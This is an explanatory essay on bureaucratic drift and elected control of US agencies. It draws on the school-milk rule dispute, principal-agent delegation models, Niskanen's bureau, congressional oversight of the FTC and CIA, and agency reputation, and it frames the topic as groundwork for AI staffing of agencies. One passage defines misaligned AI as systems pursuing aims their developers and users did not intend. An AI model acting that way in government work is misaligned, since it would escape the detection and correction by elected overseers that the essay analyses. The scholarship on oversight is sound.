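# How Government Agencies Have Escaped Elected Control, and What AI Staffing Would Change

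## What elected control of an agency means

A government agency, such as a tax office, police bureau or food inspectorate, is an organisation that carries out laws under the command of elected politicians. Voters elect presidents and legislators, who write the laws, approve the budgets and choose the agency's leaders. Unelected staff do nearly everything else, including drafting detailed rules, deciding individual cases and running operations. Elected control is the ability of elected officials to learn what an agency does and to change it. An agency has autonomy when it can follow its own preferences because elected officials cannot stop it, or find that stopping it is not worth what it would take.

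In the United States, which supplies most of the cases here, hardly anyone saw a "bureaucracy" to worry about for the first century and a half. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson counts about 3,000 civilian officials at the start of the nineteenth century and nearly half a million by 1925, but he thinks these numbers are misleading. The Post Office accounted for 86 percent of the growth in federal civilian employment between 1816 and 1861, yet it had too little power, and congressmen and local interests kept it from running its own business efficiently. The army shrank from more than eight million men to half a million after the Second World War because politicians decided that it should. An enormous agency can still do what elected officials want. One danger Wilson takes seriously is discretion, the authority to choose, which an agency may use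 in ways that do not respond to the public good.

### The levers, in a dispute about school milk

The ordinary means of control are easiest to see in a dispute where nobody hid anything. In one such dispute, American politicians have argued since 2012 over which milk schools may serve with a federally supported lunch, and they have used nearly every means of control they have.

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. In 2010 Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to rewrite the nutrition standards for school meals and to base them on expert recommendations and the government's own *Dietary Guidelines*. It left the detailed limits to the department. The resulting rule, issued in January 2012, cut back salt and flavoured milk and required more whole grains, according to *USDA's Latest Update to Nutrition Standards for School Meals* (Billings, 2024).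 Working from Congress's general instruction, officials excluded whole milk from school lunches by limiting unflavoured milk to 1 percent fat and requiring flavoured milk to be fat-free.

Some schools complained, and Congress responded through the annual budget. Most agencies need Congress to approve their funding every year, and Congress can attach conditions, such as a ban on spending for a particular activity. Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, calls control of spending perhaps the most important legislative tool Congress has. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Final Rule on Milk, Whole Grains, and Sodium in School Meals*, the budget act for 2015 put off further cuts in salt and let states exempt schools from the whole-grain rule if the schools could show hardship. The act for 2017 made a similar exception for flavoured milk with 1 percent fat.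 Such conditions are much easier to pass than a separate law because they are part of a bill that has to pass anyway. However, they tend to expire, and Congress had to renew the whole-grain exemption year after year.

Appointing a new secretary changed the rule further and faster. The president picks the secretary of agriculture with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the secretary at will, while Congress can remove the secretary only by impeachment. In November 2017, under a new president and a new secretary, Sonny Perdue, the department let every school serve the 1 percent flavoured milk. In December 2018 it made the change indefinite, halved the whole-grain requirement and dropped the strictest of the planned salt limits.

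In April 2020 a federal court in Maryland threw out the 2018 rule after children's health groups sued. It found that the department had broken the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which generally requires an agency to publish a draft of a new rule, let the public comment, and explain its final version. According to Blad (2020), in *School Meals*, the published draft would have delayed the stricter standards, whereas the final rule eliminated some of them, and the court held that the two differed too much. Elected officials write these procedures, but people with a grievance enforce them by going to court. The judgment formally restored the 2012 milk rule, although pandemic waivers limited its effect, and by December 2020 Congress had used another budget act to allow the flavoured milk again.

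Reporting duties are a less visible form of control. *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, describes one such duty. Under a 1996 law, agencies must send their rules to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Congress can then overturn a rule through a shortened procedure, but the president must sign the resolution or have a veto overridden. The White House budget office also reviews significant rules.

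Hearings let legislators question officials in public, and the milk dispute shows their uses and limits. In the transcript of the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Legislative Hearing to Review S. 222, the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids* (2025), the committee's chairman, John Boozman, asks a career USDA scientist, Eve Stoody, what science had justified removing whole milk from schools. She answered that most Americans already take in too many calories and too much saturated fat, so the typical diet has little room for fattier dairy. But when Senator Roger Marshall suggested that children drank less milk after the change, she had no data on school meals that could settle it. Asked how food-stamp programmes connect to school meals, she replied that she had come to speak about the *Dietary Guidelines* and would take the question back to the department. A committee can learn only what the witness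 knows and is free to say, and nothing in this exchange obliged the department to act.

Congress needed a new statute for that. The House had passed a whole-milk bill by 330 votes to 99 in the previous Congress, but it did not become law. Coutu's *Whole Milk Back in the National School Lunch Program* reports that the next attempt passed the Senate on 20 November 2025 and the House on 15 December, and that the president signed it on 14 January 2026. In a memo issued that day, *Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act of 2025* (2026), USDA told state officials that the new law covered only the lunch programme. The statute reversed the officials' decision but still left them a good deal to decide. Four months later, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's daily gazette of rules, the department chose to extend whole milk to school breakfasts, child and adult care centres and a separate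 milk programme. It skipped the usual comments on a draft, relying on an exemption for rules about benefits, and invited comments on the finished rule instead.

Fourteen years passed between the rule and its reversal. For much of that time elected officials disagreed among themselves, and USDA carried out the instructions that Congress did enact, so the delay is a poor measure of bureaucratic resistance. It does help show how elected control works. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) divides Congress's legal control over agencies into four parts: how it designs them, what authority it delegates, which procedures it imposes and what money it grants. The strongest tools in all four usually require a law, which means majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A single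 house or committee acting alone can mostly only try to persuade an agency. The main exceptions are subpoenas, impeachment and the Senate's power to reject a nominee.

(Parliamentary countries arrange this differently. Ministers command the agencies, and the legislature can bring down the ministers.)

### Three situations that look alike

People call an agency "out of control" in three situations that have little in common.

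Sometimes the agency defies or deceives its political superiors. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, its director until 1972, ran secret campaigns against domestic political groups and hid much of what it did from the attorneys general he formally reported to.

Sometimes an agency's officials do what the executive wants, but the executive is using them to get around the legislature and the law. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly arranged money and weapons for rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off military aid to them.

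Sometimes the legislature made an agency independent on purpose. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it allowed presidents to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court struck down that protection in June 2026. An insulated agency is one that the law deliberately shields from some elected officials in this way.

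It matters which of these is happening because the remedies conflict. Giving a president more control over an agency might well stop defiance, but it would also make evading the legislature easier and undo an independence that earlier legislators had valued.

Three questions help tell the situations apart and judge how serious each one is. Could elected officials find out what the agency was doing? Could they change it? What did they have to give up to try?

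In the milk dispute, politicians could find out what the agency was doing by reading the published rules, and they changed the policy repeatedly. The changes took time, bargaining and a lot of votes, which is roughly what a democracy should expect. The difficulty of making a change matters more than it may seem, because Congress nearly always has the formal power to change an agency's conduct, if need be by abolishing the agency. A test of formal powers alone would therefore find elected control almost everywhere. In most of the cases worth studying, politicians had the power but did not dare to use it, or did not know that they had reason to.

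Deliberate independence does reasonably well on this test. The commission's rules are public, and Congress can rewrite its statute. Interfering with the commission is hard, but an elected legislature openly chose to make it hard. A fair objection is that later legislatures and presidents inherit an obstacle they never agreed to.

### Why obedience to a president is not enough

One could object that this is needlessly complicated, because the people elect the president and the president commands the agencies, so an agency that obeys the president is under democratic control.

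The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which ended the trade commissioners' protection, rests on a version of this argument. The Court held, six to three, that the president must be able to remove at will officials who wield executive power, because only then do they answer to the president, and through the president to the people. The majority drew on Alexander Hamilton's point that voters cannot tell whom to blame when several people share the executive. The argument has some merit. Perdue's department loosened the milk rule within a year of the new president's taking office, while Congress needed more than a decade to bring back whole milk. A voter who disliked the 2018 rule also knew whose administration had made it.

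But voters elect Congress too, and a statute is a decision that elected officials have already made. In 2018 the department broke the law on rulemaking by doing what the president's appointee wanted. The people who ran the Iran-Contra operation were also serving the president's policy. In both cases, obeying the president or his appointee meant disregarding what Congress had enacted. The majority in *Slaughter* remarked, quoting an earlier opinion, that freedom from presidential oversight often produces "increased subservience to congressional direction". The Court meant this as a criticism, but it implies that an agency outside the president's control may still be under the control of people whom voters chose.

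A presidential election also gives voters only crude control over agencies. They cast one vote every four years on everything the government does, and a president in a second term will not face them again. Between elections, the ability to find out what agencies are doing and to object rests largely with the legislature, the courts and the public.

Power that goes to a president is also hard to get back. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports a warning from Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority. If Congress now wanted to reduce the powers it had given to such commissions, a president would probably veto the bill, and Congress might need a supermajority to override the veto. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could block the override. Both Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never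 have delegated so much power without the protection from dismissal.

The arrangement was also less obvious at the founding than the majority made it sound. When the First Congress debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of departments, the Senate split evenly, and by Wilson's account Vice President John Adams cast the deciding vote to give the power to the president alone. Wilson thinks the departments might have become dependent on the legislature if Adams had voted the other way. Justice Sonia Sotomayor likewise argued in her *Slaughter* dissent that the early record holds a wider range of views than the majority admitted. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection from dismissal, in a ruling that the ABA Journal describes as provisional.

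So the questions about finding out, changing and cost must be asked separately about the president and Congress. An agency that is fully open with the president but hides everything from Congress is not under elected control as defined here, even if it follows orders promptly.

AI staffing means AI systems doing work that officials used to do, including drafting, deciding cases and carrying out operations. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) lists routine processing, dealing with citizens and supporting decisions among the tasks that AI could take on. Misaligned AI means an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

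## Why delegated power drifts from those who delegate it

Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what elected officials wanted when they delegated power and what the agency does with it. Political scientists usually explain it with principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Here the principal is a legislature or a president, and the agent is an agency. The agency knows things about its work that the principal does not know and cannot easily check, which economists call information asymmetry. *Delegation* (2013), a chapter of Scott Gehlbach's textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, describes the resulting trade-off. An expert agency can choose a policy that suits the circumstances better than anything legislators could write themselves, but it may also want something they do not.

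Drift is a hard problem only when an agency both knows more than the legislature and has different aims. An agency that knows more but shares the legislature's aims will do what the legislature would have done with the same knowledge. If the agency has different aims but no private knowledge, the legislature can write the right policy into law. Drift doesn't require corruption or disloyalty. The officials who took whole milk out of school lunches were following nutritional advice, and many legislators weighed the matter differently.

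### When delegation is worth the drift

The basic model treats policy as a point on a line. The legislature's ideal outcome is 0 and the agency's is b, so b measures the agency's bias. The outcome is the policy plus a shock, such as a change in technology or the economy, which only the agency sees. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s and s. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1.

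If the legislature delegates, the agency observes the shock and sets policy at b minus the shock. The outcome is then always b, and the legislature loses b². If the legislature decides for itself, it must set policy without seeing the shock, and its best choice is 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and the average loss is s²/3 (the integral of x² from −s to s, divided by 2s). Delegation is therefore worthwhile when b² is less than s²/3.

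If s = 3, the legislature loses 3 on average when it decides without the relevant information. Delegating to an agency with a bias of 1 brings a loss of only 1, so the legislature should accept the bias. A bias of 2 brings a loss of 4, so the legislature does better deciding on its own. The break-even point is a bias of about 1.7.

Even when delegating is worthwhile on average, it fairly often turns out worse than not delegating. With a bias of 1, the legislature would have done better on its own whenever the shock fell between −1 and 1, which happens a third of the time. Someone who examined only those cases would conclude that delegating had been a mistake.

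Espitia (2026) notes in *Confidence and Organizations* that delegation is valuable only insofar as it lets an organisation use what its employee knows. So a legislature should tolerate the most bias from agencies in the areas it understands least, because it gains the most from their knowledge there. Unfortunately, those are also the areas where it will find bias hardest to notice.

The legislature can also delegate within limits. Suppose it forbids any policy above 1. An agency with a bias of 2 then hits the limit two-thirds of the time, and the legislature's average loss falls from 4 to about 2.2, which is better than deciding without the agency's information. An agency too biased for full delegation can therefore be worth delegating to with a limit.

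Choosing the right cap requires some idea of how likely different shocks are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a principal that lacks this information and wants only to keep its worst possible loss small. The rule sets a fixed default, bans actions just above it, and allows some freedom beyond the ban, within partly random limits. The ban stops the agent from shifting every decision slightly in its favoured direction, because the agent will leave the default only when it wants a large change. Legislatures don't set agencies' powers at random, but laws that let officials depart from normal procedure only in an emergency use a similar hurdle. The principal still needs an upper limit on the agent's bias, and an agency that hides its aims can defeat the calculation.

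### The room between two principals

American agencies answer to both a president and Congress, and when the two disagree, an agency has room to choose its own policy. Suppose the president wants a policy set at 3, Congress wants 7, and the agency has set it at 5. The president will veto any law that raises the number, and Congress will not pass one that lowers it. The same is true at every point from 3 to 7, so the agency can choose any of them without being overruled by a new law.

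Now suppose an earlier law was meant to set policy at 4, but the agency prefers 6 and moves there. The president would like to restore 4, but Congress prefers 6 to 4 and refuses to help. An agency that wanted 9 could safely go as far as 7. Beyond that, both the president and Congress would gain from a law pulling it back. The range of policies the agency can safely choose is exactly as wide as the gap between what the president and Congress want, so the agency has no discretion when they agree.

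The example leaves out veto overrides and covers only laws. A president who can dismiss an agency's head may be able to change the policy without a new law, as the new administration did with flavoured milk in 2017. Agencies whose leaders are hard to remove therefore have the most room to drift.

Having several overseers can also weaken oversight. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models legislators who each pay for their own inquiries, but whose findings also reach the others. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to someone else, and at some levels of cost they jointly monitor less than would serve them all.

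### Making disobedience a bad bet

A principal can try to deter drift by threatening to punish it. The threat works on a calculating agency if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from disobeying. Suppose an agency would gain 10 by evading a spending restriction and lose 40 through a budget cut if caught. Overseers then need at least a 25 percent chance of catching it. If they catch only one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 4, and the agency still gains by evading the restriction. At that rate of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 100.

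Legislators cannot raise penalties indefinitely, because a budget cut that hurts an agency also hurts the voters it serves. In the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's theory, agencies gain autonomy through reputations and allies that make politicians reluctant to overrule them. A penalty that legislators would never impose counts as zero in the calculation, however large it is.

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research, that principals can discipline agents only when they can detect and document a deviation and credibly act on it. He adds that the review systems built around government AI could make departures from law easier to detect.

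### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

So far b has been just a number. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen offered an account of what agencies want. He assumed that officials seek the largest budget they can get and that only they know what their services cost. Miller and Moe (1983) explained and then criticized his model in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*.

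In Niskanen's model, the bureau knows the most that the legislature would pay for any quantity of a service, and the bureau chooses the quantity. Suppose the legislature values Q units at 20Q − Q², and producing them costs 4Q + Q². Value exceeds cost by the most at 4 units, which are worth 64 and cost 32. The bureau instead chooses 8 units, which are worth 96 and cost 96. Any more would cost more than the legislature would pay. The public gets twice the efficient amount of service and no net benefit. If costs were low enough, the bureau could get more money than it needed and spend the excess on unnecessary staff.

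The legislature in this account passively discloses what it would pay and lets the bureau choose, whereas real legislatures make the final decision on budgets. Niskanen explained this by saying that committees friendly to an agency present the full legislature with budgets it must take or leave. Miller and Moe reply that studies of appropriations committees had stressed the committees' frugality. And if friendly committees cause oversized government, much of the blame belongs to the way the legislature organises itself.

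Miller and Moe also show how much depends on who has to reveal information first. Suppose the committee conceals what it would pay, and makes the bureau say how much it would supply at each price per unit. A bureau that wants the largest budget then does best by revealing its true average cost. In the example above, the committee buys the efficient 4 units for 32. Even a committee that reveals its demand, but insists on paying a flat price per unit, ends up paying 50 for 5 units, far less than the 96 in Niskanen's version. (Miller and Moe admit that the conditions for the ideal result are unrealistic.)

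Officials may also want things besides a large budget, such as slack resources, and Niskanen himself adopted a more complicated view of their motives in 1975. The American army's contraction after the Second World War also fits the original theory poorly. These objections do not refute the more modest claim that an agency with sole knowledge of its costs can use that knowledge to get money that a better-informed legislature would refuse.

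### Patrols, alarms and procedures

When agencies know things that legislators don't, legislators need a way to find them out without doing the agency's job themselves. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, to detect and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, complain about violations and seek remedies from agencies, courts or Congress.

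McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols spend much of their time on conduct that nobody minds, while alarms direct legislators to conduct that somebody minds enough to complain about. The people complaining also do much of the work of finding that conduct, and legislators can take credit for helping them. A Congress that conducts few inspections may therefore be saving effort while keeping control. The milk dispute, in which first schools and then health groups raised the alarm, fits this description well.

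When an alarm sounds, individual legislators must still decide whether to intervene, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures that prompt them. Legislators also patrol more than the theory suggests. Loch Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003) cites Joel Aberbach's data, which suggest that patrols had become more prominent than alarms in the domestic policy areas he studied. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) likewise finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

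In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to administrative procedure. The duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments looks like a matter of fairness, but it also prevents an agency from surprising Congress with a finished policy, because opponents have time to organise and warn legislators before the agency commits itself.

Procedures can also tilt decisions towards particular groups. Any remaining doubt about a product's safety counts against the company if it must prove the product safe before selling it, but protects the company if the agency must prove harm. Postell (2023), reviewing this line of research, describes how Congress uses structure and procedure to favour the constituencies it chooses. A legislature can thus hold an agency fairly close to the original bargain without knowing the right decision in any given case, and even after the legislators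 who struck the bargain have left.

Evidence should settle how well all this works, but scholars have often assumed the answer. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that experts will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating. The other assumes that oversight is enough to prevent this.

### Had the Federal Trade Commission run away?

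In the late 1970s the Federal Trade Commission was the standard example of a runaway agency. It had brought antitrust suits against the largest oil producers and cereal manufacturers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to curb television advertising aimed at children. In September 1979 senators publicly rebuked it. Over the next two years Congress halted the rule on children's advertising, stopped the most controversial investigations and limited the commission's powers.

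Weingast and Moran argued in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), and more briefly a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, that Congress had been in control of the Federal Trade Commission nearly all along. Most of the rulemaking that senators attacked in 1979 had started in Congress or under pressure from it, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing the commission for moving too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, who became chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation he had to administer.

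Weingast and Moran argue that it was the senators who had changed, not the commission. Only two of the six members of the Senate's consumer subcommittee in 1977 had sat on it the year before. They measured senators' views by the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

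Weingast and Moran also examined the commission's caseload from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses. This happened without much visible supervision. They suggest that committees reward agencies through budgets and influence who leads them, while their staff keep an informal watch. Hearings are a "club behind the door", which Congress has little reason to use when an agency already fears it.

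The political scientist Terry Moe disputed this theory of "congressional dominance" in 1987. He objected that it left out too much, including presidents, the courts and the agency's own leaders and staff, and that it did not really show how committees got their way. The FTC evidence is consistent with that objection. Presidents appointed the commissioners throughout, and consumer protection was popular in those years. That popularity could have influenced senators, presidents and commissioners at the same time, so that the caseload tracked the subcommittee's views even if the subcommittee controlled very little.

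The caseload figures also stop just before the confrontation. After 1977 the subcommittee's views changed sharply, and the commission did not adjust quickly enough to avoid a clash. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to proceedings already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. That is plausible, but a chairman who resists his overseers for two years has some autonomy. Congress eventually won, which supports the claim that it can control a regulatory agency once it is determined to. Moe was still unconvinced in 2012, when he called the standard theory of control "limiting and even misleading in important respects" in *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*.

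Even if Weingast and Moran are right, their result is only partly reassuring. The subcommittee was well to the left of the Senate for most of 1966 to 1976. An agency that follows such a subcommittee obeys a few elected officials, and the rest of Congress might have chosen differently.

### Why a quiet committee proves so little

Committees may hold few hearings because agencies are obedient and there is nothing to correct, or because agencies have escaped and the committees do not know it or have given up. If hearings are about equally likely to be scarce in either case, their scarcity should not change anyone's mind. Earlier scholars had taken it as a sign that agencies were independent. Weingast wrote in *The congressional-bureaucratic system* that much of the previous evidence on the question "is not evidence at all". He had a point, but it also limits his own side, because a scarcity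 of hearings cannot establish obedience either.

Better evidence comes from checking whether an agency changes its behavior when its overseers' wishes change, as Weingast and Moran tried to do. Investigators can also open the agency's files years later and compare what it did with what its overseers believed it was doing. This is rare, but a Senate committee under Frank Church did it with the American intelligence agencies in 1975.

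*Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (Johnson, 2004) tested the optimistic theories of oversight against that history. It concluded that, contrary to those theories, weak legislative review during the Cold War had allowed "a dangerous erosion of civil liberties". Johnson had worked as Church's assistant on the investigation, so he was not a detached observer.

Fire alarms depend on outsiders who can see what an agency is doing. A dairy company can read a milk rule in the government gazette, but a person whose letters the CIA secretly opens does not know there is anything to complain about. Johnson notes that the secret agencies have few interest groups around them and that journalists can see little of what they do. Congress created the CIA in 1947, but the alarm that led to the investigation came only in late 1974, when the *New York Times* reported that the agency had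 spied on Americans at home. Investigators then found illegal mail openings and wiretaps, and intelligence files on more than a million citizens.

For much of that time, some of the people responsible for supervision thought it was adequate. According to *Watchdog Committee Question*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, Congressman Paul Kilday argued against a new oversight committee in 1961. He noted that the agency had appeared before various committees 46 times in 1959 and 1960 and, he said, had always answered fully and candidly. By then the CIA was already opening Americans' mail. The number of meetings or hearings reveals little about what overseers learned.

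Some overseers preferred not to know what the agencies were doing. In 1973 the director of central intelligence, James Schlesinger, tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of the CIA's operations abroad. Stennis stopped him: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" The Church Committee found that those in charge of the intelligence agencies had made abuses possible partly by delegating broad authority without adequate guidelines, by failing to follow up signs of wrongdoing, and by "a reluctance to know" about secret programmes. So a committee may be quiet because its members do not want responsibility for what they would hear, and have chosen to keep the probability of detection in the deterrence rule close to zero.

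Congress responded with patrols. Both houses set up permanent intelligence committees, and Johnson counts roughly three years of intense investigation in response to alarms between 1975 and 2003, compared with 28 years of routine patrols of varying quality. Alarms from this part of government were too rare to rely on, even though the theory predicts that Congress would prefer them.

Johnson's test does not overturn the fire-alarm theory for agencies that work in public. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do. But ordinary agencies also do things that outsiders cannot easily see. When a food inspector decides not to look inside a factory, the customers who might have complained will probably never find out.

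## Reputation, client groups and committee allies

An agency can work in full public view and still escape control if politicians expect to lose more by overruling it than by giving way. In 1905 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, lost a fight over the national forest reserves to Gifford Pinchot, who ran the forestry bureau in the Department of Agriculture. Pinchot wanted to take over the reserves from the Department of the Interior. Two years earlier Cannon had denounced the transfer on the House floor, calling the bureau a "cheat and a fraud", and the House had sided with him. In 1905 some of the members who had applauded that speech backed Pinchot.

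Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, describes how Pinchot publicised his bureau's work heavily and, with the help of friends in science and the professions, persuaded much of the press that nobody else understood forests as well. He also gathered supporters who otherwise had little in common, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade. Once he had the reserves, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act had not provided for. Cannon's allies protested that an official was making law. One politician complained about the bureau's "publicity machine", which mailed more than nine million circulars a year. He said that Congress usually found out what people wanted before legislating, and that Pinchot did the reverse.

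### Why politicians give way

Carpenter calls an agency autonomous only when politicians and organised interests defer to it even though they would have preferred something else. He argues that agencies become autonomous by having aims of their own, proving that they can carry them out, and earning a reputation among many different groups for a service that nobody else provides. Politicians who can get the same service elsewhere need not accept the agency's terms, and if all its admirers belong to one party, the other can attack it at little political risk. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* applies this to environmental agencies, advising them to court hunters, fishers and business leaders as well as environmentalists.

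A member of Congress who tried to cut Pinchot's budget in 1906 would have offended conservationists, women's clubs and some ranchers. Congress also had no comparable body of foresters to replace Pinchot's.

The Department of the Interior is Carpenter's main evidence that formal power is not enough. It managed vast public lands, paid Civil War veterans billions of dollars in pensions, and had beneficiaries in every state. But on pensions it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, wanted. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to spend, largely at its own discretion, on irrigating dry western land. Its Reclamation Service squandered the money, and about a decade later Congress put all the projects under outside review and tight budget control. Size and expertise don't explain the difference between Interior and Carpenter's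 two successes, Agriculture and the Post Office. Agriculture was one of the smallest departments and full of scientists, while the Post Office was enormous and had hardly any.

The theory could be circular, since it is easy to credit any agency that wins with a good reputation. The Pinchot case partly answers this objection, because he lost, campaigned, and then won. But President Theodore Roosevelt, who had just won an election by a landslide, also wanted the transfer, and Pinchot beat the Speaker with his support. In 1907 Congress barred presidents from creating new reserves in six western states. Pinchot became vulnerable once he no longer had a president's support, and in January 1910 President Taft dismissed him for insubordination. No president ever dismissed the far more famous J. Edgar Hoover. The Forest Service still has the forests.

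### Who built rural mail delivery?

In the 1880s the Post Office seemed unlikely to gain autonomy. According to the Richmond Fed, it had more patronage jobs, which parties give to their supporters, than all other departments combined, and it ran million-dollar deficits every year. Farm families had to collect their mail from a village post office. In Carpenter's account, postal officials started with small experiments, cut the deficit and built support among farmers, merchants and moral reformers, until Congress accepted services it had earlier refused. John Wanamaker, a department-store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, ran the first trials of free delivery outside the cities.

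The political scientist Samuel Kernell objected that Congress had driven rural delivery. Wanamaker's campaign failed, and he complained that the department's "real boss" was Congress. After he left in 1893, legislators pushed for a rural experiment, offering $10,000, then $20,000, then $40,000, while two postmasters general resisted. NALC's *Rural delivery*, a history from the letter carriers' union, reports that one of them, Wilson Bissell, said he would need at least $20 million, a figure that turned out to be guesswork. The first routes opened in October 1896 in West Virginia, the home state of Bissell's successor.

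Kernell and Michael McDonald also looked at who got the early routes. A new Republican congressman who had narrowly beaten a sitting Democrat and was running again could expect about 17 routes in his district, while a Democrat who had just taken a Republican seat could expect one or two. Republicans controlled Congress, and Kernell doubted that their caucus could have distributed the routes more usefully. What Carpenter called autonomy looked to Kernell like delegation to an agency that was doing what the majority wanted.

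Carpenter (2001), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, replied that Kernell had the sequence wrong. Wanamaker had prompted farmers to petition Congress in 1891. After those petitions and some successful trials, he asked for $6 million, which Congress refused. Bissell balked because he thought $10,000 was too little to be worth spending. Petitions multiplied only after 1898, when postal officials announced that a community had to submit one to get a route. On this view, the officials created much of the demand that Congress then responded to.

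Carpenter is more convincing on how the demand arose, and Kernell on what happened afterwards. Carpenter's own definition of autonomy requires that politicians preferred something else, but by 1902 Republicans were begging for routes. One Indiana congressman warned the department that a late start would cost him hundreds of votes. Carpenter acknowledges in his reply that spending levelled off after 1908 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted.

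The wishes of Congress are also hard to treat as independent of what the agency did, because an agency whose services change what voters know may also change what its overseers want. *Delivering the Vote* (2016) finds that rural mail delivery moved representatives' positions towards those of their rural constituents on issues such as temperance and immigration, though only in counties with newspapers.

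The Post Office's later programmes met more organised resistance. Bankers' associations fought postal savings banks. In response, postal officials cited the financial panic of 1907 and immigrants' distrust of private banks, and they won support from farm groups, journalists and welfare reformers. Congress authorised the banks in 1910. In 1912 it created the parcel post and gave the postmaster general unprecedented power to set prices. By 1913 the department was taking business from private carriers.

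The Post Office offers the best, though less well-known, example of autonomy in Carpenter's sense. Since the 1870s it had policed the mails for pornography and gambling, with the support of a wide range of moral reform groups. After 1905 Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to turn this power against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. Most people would probably be glad they refused, so an agency's ability to resist elected politicians is not always bad for democracy.

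### The iron triangle as an exchange

The successful agencies Carpenter describes had many kinds of supporters, but an iron triangle can work with far fewer kinds. An iron triangle is a lasting alliance between an agency, the legislative committee that funds it and the groups it serves. The standard American example involves the Army Corps of Engineers, a branch of the army that also builds civilian dams, levees and harbours.

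| | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| The Corps | Projects in members' districts, and the engineering studies that justify them | Funding, new authority, and protection from presidents who want to reorganise it |
| The committees | Authorisation and money | Credit with voters, and the loyalty of colleagues whose projects they approve |
| Local water users, ports and contractors | Votes, campaign support and favourable testimony | Flood protection, water or business, mostly at other taxpayers' expense |

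The exchange works because the benefits of a project are local and the costs are national. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings $60 million in benefits, all to one congressional district. The country loses $40 million. But if all 435 districts share the cost equally, that district pays only about $230,000, so its representative has a strong reason to want the dam.

One representative cannot pass the bill alone, so suppose a bare majority of 218 agree to support one another's dams. Each of their districts pays about $50 million towards the 218 dams and receives $60 million, so all 218 districts gain. The other 217 districts pay $50 million each and receive nothing, and the country loses about $8.7 billion.

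According to Facing South's *Over A Barrel*, Congress will usually authorise a project if the Army Corps of Engineers approves it, the local congressman supports it, and that congressman has supported his colleagues' projects. Jenkins and Gray (2015) found that members of Congress from along the Mississippi were especially likely to support the early flood-control bills, and that this regional difference disappeared once the money reached more of the country.

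### The dam on the Kings River

The political scientist Arthur Maass made the Corps' alliance with Congress famous in *Muddy Waters* (1951), which includes the chapter *The Kings River Project in the Basin of the Great Central Valley*. The Kings River flows into California's Central Valley, where farmers wanted a dam to control floods and store water. In 1940 the Corps and Interior's Bureau of Reclamation, the successor to the Reclamation Service, each sent Congress plans for much the same dam at Pine Flat.

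They differed over who would build and run it, and under which laws. Reclamation law let each owner use water from a federal project on no more than 160 acres. An owner with more land could get project water for the excess only by agreeing to sell that excess at a price that left out the value the project added. One company in the area owned a tract of more than 60,000 acres. Franklin Roosevelt decided that the dam was mainly for irrigation and that the Bureau should build it. Local water users preferred the Corps, at first mainly because they feared the Bureau would interfere with their existing water rights.

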